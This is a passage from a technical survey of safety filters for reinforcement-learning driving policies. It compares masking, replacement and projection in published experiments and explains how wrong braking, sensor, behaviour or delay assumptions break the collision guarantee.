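With SAC, random replacement also scored higher than projection, at −0.15 compared with −0.20. Replacement had the best average over all five variants, but it did not score best in every comparison, and the scores varied widely. For discrete PPO, the standard deviation was 0.16 with replacement and 0.14 with masking, both larger than the difference between their averages. On the pendulum, most versions scored about the same.

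The choice of replacement action also mattered. Using a fail-safe controller instead of a random safe action lowered the discrete PPO score from −0.13 to −0.34 but raised the continuous PPO score from −0.39 to −0.27.

The next table shows how the recorded action affected the quadrotor scores, with random safe actions used for replacement.

| Recorded for training | PPO discrete, replacement | PPO discrete, projection | TD3, replacement | TD3, projection |
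|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Chosen action with penalty | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Executed action | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Both | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

As the theory suggests, recording the executed action harmed PPO but not TD3. The discrete PPO policy with replacement also remained dependent on its filter, which changed 82% of its actions, compared with 2% when training recorded the chosen action. Averaged over all five variants, the penalty produced the best scores for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, but warn that it may need more careful tuning for other tasks.

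These results are weak evidence about driving because three of the five variants used continuous actions, for which the rescaling mask had to discard safe actions outside a centred box. A driving mask that checks a list of actions can keep every one that passes. But the box does not fully explain the results, because masking also scored below random replacement with both discrete algorithms, and it scored best with TD3, where the box applied.

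The tasks may favour replacement. The quadrotor only has to stay near a point inside its safe region, so a random safe action probably does little harm. On a motorway, a random safe action could be a lane change that takes the car away from its exit. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to transfer, because engineers often describe complex systems with simple models plus a disturbance. They also call for comparisons on more complex tasks before anyone makes stronger claims.

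### Cruise control with a safe range of accelerations

Brosowsky's *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (2023) describes a driving comparison that he and colleagues first published in 2021. A policy trained with TD3 controls the acceleration of a car following another vehicle, with a target time gap of 2 s. Rules based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety give a safe range of accelerations for each situation. Within this range, the car can avoid a rear-end collision even if the vehicle ahead brakes fully without warning.

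One version, ConstraintNet, has a final network layer whose output always lies in the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues class it as masking, although it does not use ones and zeros. Such a layer can compute a weighted average of the range's two limits. For a range from −4 to 1 m/s², equal weights give −1.5 m/s². The other two constrained versions clip the output, so any value above 1 m/s² becomes 1 m/s². In the projection version, the clipping is part of the network. In the third version, the clipping happens after the network and counts as part of the environment.

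When the safe accelerations form a single range, clipping is the same as moving to the nearest safe value, so the last two versions apply identical corrections. They differ only in how they learn. In the projection version, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² whether the network outputs 3 or 2.9, so the gradient is zero and training can't use it to improve the network. In ConstraintNet, changing the weights always changes the acceleration.

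None of the constrained policies crashed, and all versions were about equally comfortable. ConstraintNet converged fastest and trained most stably, though Krasowski and colleagues describe its speed advantage over projection as slight. ConstraintNet and the version with clipping after the network kept the desired time gap most accurately. The clipping version also corrects actions after the policy has chosen them, so the projection version's lower accuracy probably comes from its zero gradient, not from the correction itself.

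The car in this experiment only had to control its speed behind one vehicle. A lane change would need a more complicated safe set, which might affect the three versions differently.

### Motorway driving with continuous control

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, replaced the manoeuvres of the 2020 motorway system with direct control of acceleration and turning rate. A control barrier function h measures how much safety margin the car has left, for example the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the required safe distance. The filter allows only controls that satisfy

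dh/dt ≥ −γ·h.

With Wang's default value of γ = 3 per second, a car with 10 m to spare may lose margin at up to 30 m/s. With 1 m to spare, the limit is 3 m/s, and with no margin, the car may not lose any. The filter picks the allowed combination of acceleration and turning rate closest to the one the policy chose.

Training and the first test used highD, the same source of recorded traffic as the 2020 study. A second test used SUMO's reactive traffic. The last column of the table shows the highD results when the agents drove without their filters.

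| Agent | Goal reached, highD | Goal reached, SUMO | Collisions on highD without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never filtered | 83.4% | 88.0% | 3.1% |
| Projection | 93.2% | 68.8% | 29.3% |
| Projection with penalty | 88.1% | 82.4% | 4.3% |
| Three-action mask of 2020 | 85.7% | Not tested | 23% |

With the filter in place, neither projection agent had a collision in either test. On highD, both reached the goal more often than the agent with the three-action mask. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the masked agent may have done worse because its three actions were too coarse.

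The comparison is not well controlled. The mask's goal-reaching rate of 85.7% matches that of neither masked agent in the 2020 study. The collision rate without the mask is 23% in both studies, so Wang probably reused earlier results instead of retesting the old agent. The new scenarios lasted 40 s, about three times as long as the original journeys. The new safety constraints also use a reaction time of zero, which permits shorter gaps. With the braking value from the 2020 study, leaving out the reaction time reduces the safe distance in the motorway example from 25 m to 14 m.

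Comparing each filter with its own unfiltered baseline avoids some of these problems. Projection raised goal-reaching on highD by almost 10 percentage points, whereas the mask lowered it by 7.5 points for the better of the two 2020 agents. In SUMO, however, projection without a penalty lowered it by 19 points, so the highD result alone does not show that continuous control makes a safe car less cautious.

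The penalty had a clearer benefit. It grows with the size of the correction, so changing the chosen acceleration by half the maximum deducts 25 points, compared with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. With the filter removed, the agent trained with this penalty collided far less often than the other projection agent, and it left the road in 0.3% of scenarios instead of 18.9%. A policy cannot learn this way from an ordinary mask, because the policy never proposes a blocked action.

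### Choosing a method

Masking works well when the list of actions is short and the verifier is fast. When checks are slow, replacing an unsafe action with a ready fail-safe manoeuvre works better, unless the software has to find every safe action before it can pick a replacement at random.

Replacement needs a fallback that is always available, and a poor fallback makes the car drive badly whenever the policy proposes something unsafe. Training can improve the fallback. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests learned fallback policies on a simple vehicle model. On the paper's measure, the region from which the vehicle could safely arrive was 0.33 with the learned fallback and 0.23 with a hand-designed one. The vehicle was safe in every test and followed its path more accurately than it did with a high penalty for violations, the only other fully safe method. The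 paper compares its method with penalties and constrained training but not with masking.

Projection or a continuous mask suits fine control better than a mask over discrete actions. Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, use barrier functions in a cruise controller for commercial vehicles. The controller's policy chooses both the gear and the engine torque to save fuel. The gears are already discrete, but dividing torque into a few steps could waste fuel, and dividing it into many would require many checks.

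Krasowski and colleagues generally advise against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or similar constraints. Projection is complicated to implement and, in their tests, intervened more often than replacement. They note that a car can combine methods, for example by switching to a fail-safe controller when projection finds no solution. A mask could also select the manoeuvre while projection adjusts the acceleration within it. The verifier would then have to check every trajectory the adjustment could produce, not just the one the planner first proposed.

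## Where the safety claim breaks down

A car with a masked policy causes no collisions as long as the verifier's assumptions are true. These assumptions cover how hard vehicles can brake, what the sensors report, how other people behave, and whether the ego vehicle follows the path that the verifier checked. If one of them is false, the mask can allow a dangerous action, and the induction argument for the car's safety fails from that step on. More cautious assumptions reduce this risk but make the mask block more actions that are safe.

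### Braking on a wet road

In the motorway example, the right lane change passed because the calculation let every vehicle brake at 11.5 m/s². Suppose rain limits the ego vehicle to 8 m/s², while the others have better tyres and still manage 11.5. The ego vehicle again drives at 35 m/s and cannot brake until the lane change ends after 2 s. The gap it needs is now

v·T + v²/(2·8) − vl²/(2·11.5),

where v is its own speed, T is the commitment time and vl is the speed of the vehicle ahead.

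| Manoeuvre | Other vehicle | Gap available | Gap needed, dry | Gap needed, wet | Result in the wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change right | Leader, middle lane | 90 m | 84 m | 107 m | Fails |
| Change right | Truck, right lane | 120 m | 102 m | 126 m | Fails |
| Keep the lane for 0.4 s | Leader, middle lane | 90 m | 28 m | 51 m | Passes |
| Change left | Leader, middle lane | 90 m | 84 m | 107 m | Fails |
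| Change left | Car behind, left lane | 25 m at the end | 29 m | 10 m | Passes |

The correct mask is now (0, 1, 0), but a verifier that still uses 11.5 m/s² returns (0, 1, 1). If the policy chose the right lane and the truck braked fully from the start, the ego vehicle would hit it at about 9 m/s (34 km/h).

A lower braking value in the verifier would block the lane change to the right, but the last row shows that a lower value is not always more cautious. When the ego vehicle is in front, weaker braking gives the driver behind more time, so the required gap falls from 29 m to 10 m. If the road were drier than estimated, the ego vehicle could brake at 11.5 m/s², and the 25 m gap behind it would be too short. The verifier therefore needs a range of braking values, using the weakest plausible value when the ego vehicle has to stop behind another vehicle and the strongest when another vehicle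 has to stop behind it.

Unequal brakes also complicate the safe-distance formula. The car behind is faster and brakes harder than the car ahead, so the two come closest while both are still moving. It therefore needs a gap of 10 m, rather than the 6 m found by subtracting one stopping distance from the other. The formula that Koschi and Althoff use covers this case separately.

The cautious range leaves the ego vehicle less room. At constant speeds, the vehicle could stay in its lane for about 8 s before the gap to the leader became too short, compared with 12 s on a dry road. An adaptive shield like the one Feng and colleagues built for a train could recover some of the lost room by measuring the brakes, but its guarantee would be probabilistic.

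### Testing the limits against recordings

The acceleration limits assumed for other vehicles can be wrong too. The motorway paper assumes 11.5 m/s², whereas SPOT, the prediction program, uses 8 m/s² by default. After 2 s of braking at 11.5 m/s², a car is 23 m behind the position it would have reached at constant speed, but a prediction based on 8 m/s² extends back only 16 m. A manoeuvre that took the ego vehicle into the missing 7 m would pass the safety check. If the limits are too large, the predicted areas leave the ego vehicle little room.

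To find suitable limits, Krasowski and colleagues suggest a reachset conformance test. A reachset is the set of states that a model can reach, and the model conforms if this set contains what real vehicles did. The test has four steps:

1. Take a recorded vehicle's position and speed at one moment.
2. Compute the area that the model allows it to reach at each later time step.
3. Check whether the recorded position lies inside that area at every step.
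4. If it does not, widen the limits until it does.

For example, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 9 m/s² covers 42 m in 2 s. With a limit of 8 m/s², the predicted area starts at 44 m, so the test fails. A limit of 9 m/s² is just enough for it to pass.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes reachset conformance from trace conformance, which requires a single movement permitted by the model to match the whole recording. Reachset conformance is weaker because it checks each time step separately. A recorded car could pass by being at the rear edge of its predicted area after one second and at the front edge after two, even if no permitted movement connects the two positions. The weaker standard is enough for a driving mask if the test starts from every moment in the recording, since the verifier also begins a new prediction at every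 check. In this example, the test that starts at the one-second mark would detect that the model does not permit the car's next movement.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents conformant models as a systematic way to obtain the enlarged sets that safety verification needs, but the reliability of these sets still depends on the recordings. Koschi and Althoff found no violation among 1,074 recorded vehicles, which is compatible with up to about one vehicle in 360 exceeding the limits. Dry-road recordings can show other vehicles' maximum braking, but determining the ego vehicle's weakest braking requires tests in rain and on ice.

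Outliers create another difficulty. The highest acceleration limit that Koschi and Althoff's software had to set for a vehicle on public roads was 15.1 m/s². Applying this limit to all traffic would almost double the radius of every predicted circle after 2 s, from 16 m to 30 m. An engineer who thinks the value came from a measurement error can discard it and keep the smaller circle, but if the vehicle really did accelerate that hard, the mask will be unsafe around other vehicles that do the same.

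### What the sensors miss

A verifier can apply correct limits and still approve an unsafe action if its measurements of surrounding traffic are wrong. On the dry road, the right lane change passed the check with 6 m to spare behind the leader. If the leader were travelling at 27 m/s rather than the measured 30 m/s, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 92 m but have 90 m.

The usual remedy is to check the worst case within the measurement error. If distances are accurate to 2 m and speeds to 1 m/s, the lane change needs 87 m and at least 88 m is available, so it still passes. If the speed error could be 2 m/s, the lane change needs 89 m and fails. Less accurate sensors therefore make the car more cautious without making it less safe, provided the actual error never exceeds the stated limit. Krasowski and colleagues point out in their survey that the perception software needs its own verification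 to establish that limit.

A wrong label can be as serious as a wrong position. SPOT's default acceleration limit is 1 m/s² for pedestrians and 3.5 m/s² for cyclists. If the car mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, it predicts a deviation of at most 2 m from constant speed after 2 s, but the cyclist can deviate by 7 m. A designer can use the larger limit whenever the label is uncertain, but the car then has to keep further away from pedestrians.

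The worst error is to miss a road user, because an undetected motorcyclist has no predicted occupancy. SPOT adds imaginary traffic, called phantom road users, at the edges of the field of view, but this does not protect against missed detections inside it. SPOT defines the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect everyone, so it adds no phantoms there. If the detector is unreliable beyond 60 m, the engineer has to end the field of view at 60 m and have the car drive as if it could see no farther.

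SPOT uses phantoms to cover traffic that the car cannot see. In the car's own lane, it places a stationary obstacle, the worst case for a car approaching from behind. On a crossing road, it places a vehicle that may have any speed up to the assumed maximum.

An ego vehicle that is 4.5 m long and stands 3 m before a 4 m wide conflict zone has to move 11.5 m to clear the zone. If it accelerates at 4 m/s² for 0.4 s and then at the fail-safe rate of 8 m/s², this takes 1.9 s. With a speed limit of 50 km/h and SPOT's 20% allowance for speeding, a hidden car could cover 31 m in that time. The ego vehicle may go only if it can see at least 31 m along the crossing road. If a parked van limits its view to 20 m, it has to creep forward or wait, even when the road is empty.

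Remembering what was visible earlier can reduce this waiting. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tracks which states hidden road users could be in over time, and combines this with a planner that considers what the ego vehicle might or might not see next. Suppose the ego vehicle has just seen 60 m of empty road when a passing lorry blocks its view. One second later, a hidden car could have come no closer than 43 m, so there is still time to cross. Placing a phantom car directly behind the lorry would have prevented the crossing. Nyberg and colleagues report less conservative driving with the collision guarantee intact, but demonstrate it only in a simulated scenario.

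*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converts the areas that phantom vehicles could reach into speed limits for the ego vehicle. The method plans a trajectory that makes progress together with a fallback, and the team tested it in simulation and at real junctions with blocked views. A mask could use the same idea by approving an action only if a safe continuation exists for each thing the car might see next. The verifier would then have to check several continuations per action, making an already slow computation slower.

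### When other people break the rules

During their test drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff counted how often SPOT had to loosen a rule because someone had broken it. The table gives these counts as shares of 90,779 motor vehicles, 15,650 pedestrians and 4,770 cyclists. These totals probably count the same road user again at each planning step.

| Assumption | Initial limit | Share of cases outside it | Largest adjusted limit |
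|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration or braking of motor vehicles | 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 15.1 m/s² |
| Speed of motor vehicles | 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | 3.4 times the speed limit |
| Motor vehicles stay in permitted lanes | – | 2.27% | Rule dropped |
| Speed of pedestrians | 2 m/s | 5.83% | 6.8 m/s |
| Acceleration of pedestrians | 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 7.4 m/s² |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | – | 31.07% | Rule dropped |

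Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to imprecise measurements or missing map data, and only some to misconduct. They consider the initial limits reasonable because the average adjusted value was only slightly higher. This argument is fair for the acceleration of cars, where the adjusted limit averaged 9.5 m/s², but less convincing for the speed of pedestrians, where it averaged 3.4 m/s, 70% above the original limit. Even without the 0.5 m/s that the software adds as a margin, that speed is closer to a jog than a walk. In their car-park test, they had already doubled the pedestrians' acceleration limit to 2 m/s².

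The adjustment protects the car only after someone has exceeded the assumed limit. A pedestrian who stands at the kerb and suddenly accelerates at 3 m/s² moves 6 m in 2 s, while the prediction made just before allowed for only 2 m. The next check uses a higher limit, but by then the car may have no safe trajectory left. Higher limits from the start would cover this pedestrian, but the car would then have to slow down for everyone standing near the road.

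Legal safety deliberately excludes such crashes because the ego vehicle does not cause them. It also excludes crashes caused by a driver who cuts in too closely. If a car pulls in 5 m ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed of 35 m/s and brakes fully, the ego vehicle travels more than 11 m before its own brakes respond. The two cars collide at about 4 m/s even if they brake equally hard. SPOT leaves this manoeuvre out of its prediction because the other driver has to keep a safe distance when merging, so the mask does nothing to prevent the collision.

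The mask also treats all approved actions as equally safe. Driving beside a swerving car for a long time may be lawful, but dropping back would be wiser. The reward can teach the policy to prefer dropping back without affecting the guarantee, because the policy still chooses only from approved actions.

If a crash has become unavoidable, the mask rules out every action and so can't favour a collision at 5 km/h over one at 50. Koschi and Althoff propose switching to a separate reactive mode that limits the damage. This separation is sensible, but the car has to recognise early enough that no safe option remains.

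### When the car leaves the verified path

Even a correct check protects the car only along the trajectory it covers. In the earlier junction example, the check allowed an ego vehicle travelling at 6 m/s to slow down at 2 m/s² for 0.4 s and then brake fully, because it would stop after 3.9 m and the conflict zone began at 4 m. If the vehicle's real speed is 6.2 m/s, this 0.2 m/s error makes the approved action unsafe, because the vehicle stops after 4.1 m with its front bumper in the path of crossing traffic.

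To prevent this, engineers can enlarge the area the ego vehicle occupies in the check by its largest possible deviation from the planned path. A car 1.8 m wide that may drift 0.3 m to either side counts as 2.4 m wide. The car then has to wait at some gaps it could have driven through. Koschi and Althoff added safety margins of this kind in the car park.

The largest deviation is an assumption, but developers can test it more easily than assumptions about how other road users will behave. According to Krasowski, engineers often have a model of their own vehicle or can estimate a conformant one from recorded trajectories. They can repeat a manoeuvre with worn tyres, a full load or a strong side wind, and widen the margin until it contains every run.

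Delays can invalidate the check as well. At 35 m/s, each tenth of a second between the measurement and the start of a manoeuvre adds 3.5 m to the gap needed. The dry-road lane change had 6 m to spare, so it becomes unsafe after a delay of 0.17 s. The verifier has to plan for the moment when the manoeuvre will begin, and the car must reject any result that arrives after that. The car-park system used a constant time offset for this purpose. The prediction then has to cover the extra time, which makes the predicted area larger. With an offset of 0.4 s, the circle for the end of a 2 s manoeuvre grows from 16 m to 23 m.

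### Why a safe car waits

All these remedies enlarge an area or a margin, and in dense traffic the areas soon cover the road. Suppose every car on a motorway travels at 35 m/s and follows 1.5 s behind the next, a gap of about 52 m. If the ego vehicle must commit to a lane change for 2 s, it needs 70 m to the vehicle ahead in the new lane and 11 m to the one behind. Including its own length, it needs about 86 m, so no gap is large enough. If it could abort the lane change at any time and checked again every 0.4 s, it would need only about 30 m.

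Krasowski and colleagues excluded a complex T-junction at Neuköllner Strasse in the Aachen recordings from their city study because the masked agent mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal. They explain that the verifier did not consider traffic lights and signs.

For example, if a car is waiting at a red light 5 m from the conflict zone, SPOT predicts that it could get there in just over a second. The ego vehicle needs 1.9 s to cross from a standstill, so the action fails. When the ego vehicle has a green light, the crossing traffic has a red one, and at a busy junction a car is usually waiting there. The mask therefore blocks the ego vehicle when it is its turn to cross.

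The published goal-reaching rates are low, even though the exclusion limits them to places where the method worked to some extent. Krasowski later traced the low rates mainly to cars waiting until the junction was certain to be free, because the check ignored right of way.

### Which remedies weaken the guarantee

If the prediction includes right-of-way rules, it assumes that the waiting car will not enter the junction on red, so the ego vehicle can go. The same rules would have helped on the road near Munich, in one of the few situations where Koschi and Althoff found no new safe trajectory. Their software lacked the priority data, so it predicted that an oncoming vehicle might turn across the ego vehicle's path.

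Adding priority rules weakens the guarantee. The present city verifier never assumes that anyone will stop, so it protects the car even from a driver who ignores a red light, as long as it has detected the vehicle. With priority rules, the car loses this protection. SPOT drops the rule for a driver who has visibly broken it, but a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s needs 12 m to stop, so at 5 m from the line it can no longer stop in time and has not yet broken the rule. A designer could close part of this gap by applying the rule only to drivers who are still able to stop, but the car would remain unprotected from a driver who could stop and drives on anyway.

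Rules for the ego vehicle, by contrast, remove actions from the allowed set and leave the collision guarantee unchanged. In a motorway simulation, *SanDRA*, the system that checks manoeuvres suggested by a language model, followed the safe-distance rule best when the verifier included formal traffic rules. It also used emergency braking more often and covered less distance, especially in dense traffic. Set-based prediction led to larger gaps than predicting only the most likely movement, but it often caused unnecessary braking. Combining it with traffic rules still produced the most driving steps that were both collision-free and lawful.

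Interaction-aware prediction accounts for how vehicles influence one another. Some forms of it do not affect the safety guarantee. For example, SPOT has an optional step that prevents a predicted vehicle from passing through a stationary one, which only removes impossible movements. But assuming that other drivers will be courteous weakens the guarantee. In the motorway example, the shield would allow the left lane change if it assumed that the driver behind would slow down at 2.5 m/s² during the manoeuvre. He would then be 30 m behind at the ego vehicle's speed, and would need a gap of only 11 m. Most drivers would probably slow down, but if he did not, the ego vehicle would have pulled in too closely and would be at fault in a crash.

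Predictions learned from each driver's behaviour carry a similar risk. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes learning reachable sets online. These sets can be much smaller than worst-case sets, because a driver who has held a steady speed for a minute will probably keep holding it. But the driver may still brake fully for a deer, and a guarantee against collisions would require the learned set to include full braking.

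Krasowski suggests combining set-based and probabilistic predictions because set-based predictions can leave few decisions open, while probabilistic ones may ignore a movement that is almost as likely as the one they predict. The combination keeps the hard guarantee only if the policy uses the probabilities just to choose among approved actions. If the probabilities also determine which actions are approved, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

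A better fail-safe planner can reduce waiting without weakening the shield, because the verifier still checks each fail-safe manoeuvre against the full prediction. In the junction example with a stopped car beyond the crossing, the mask blocked all three positive accelerations because neither fail-safe manoeuvre passed both tests. After any of the three, a third manoeuvre that accelerates at 7 m/s² and then brakes at 8 m/s² would clear the zone in time and stop within the available 23 m, so the mask would allow six regular actions instead of three.

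Adding a third fail-safe manoeuvre would increase computing time, because the 63 regular actions could require 189 trajectories per check instead of 126. Krasowski and colleagues kept to two for this reason, and also left out a more general verification method that they expected to make the car less cautious. They add that it is difficult to decide when to switch to an advanced fail-safe planner. A car that switches too early brakes unnecessarily, but one that waits until the last safe moment depends most heavily on accurate estimates of grip, distance and delay.
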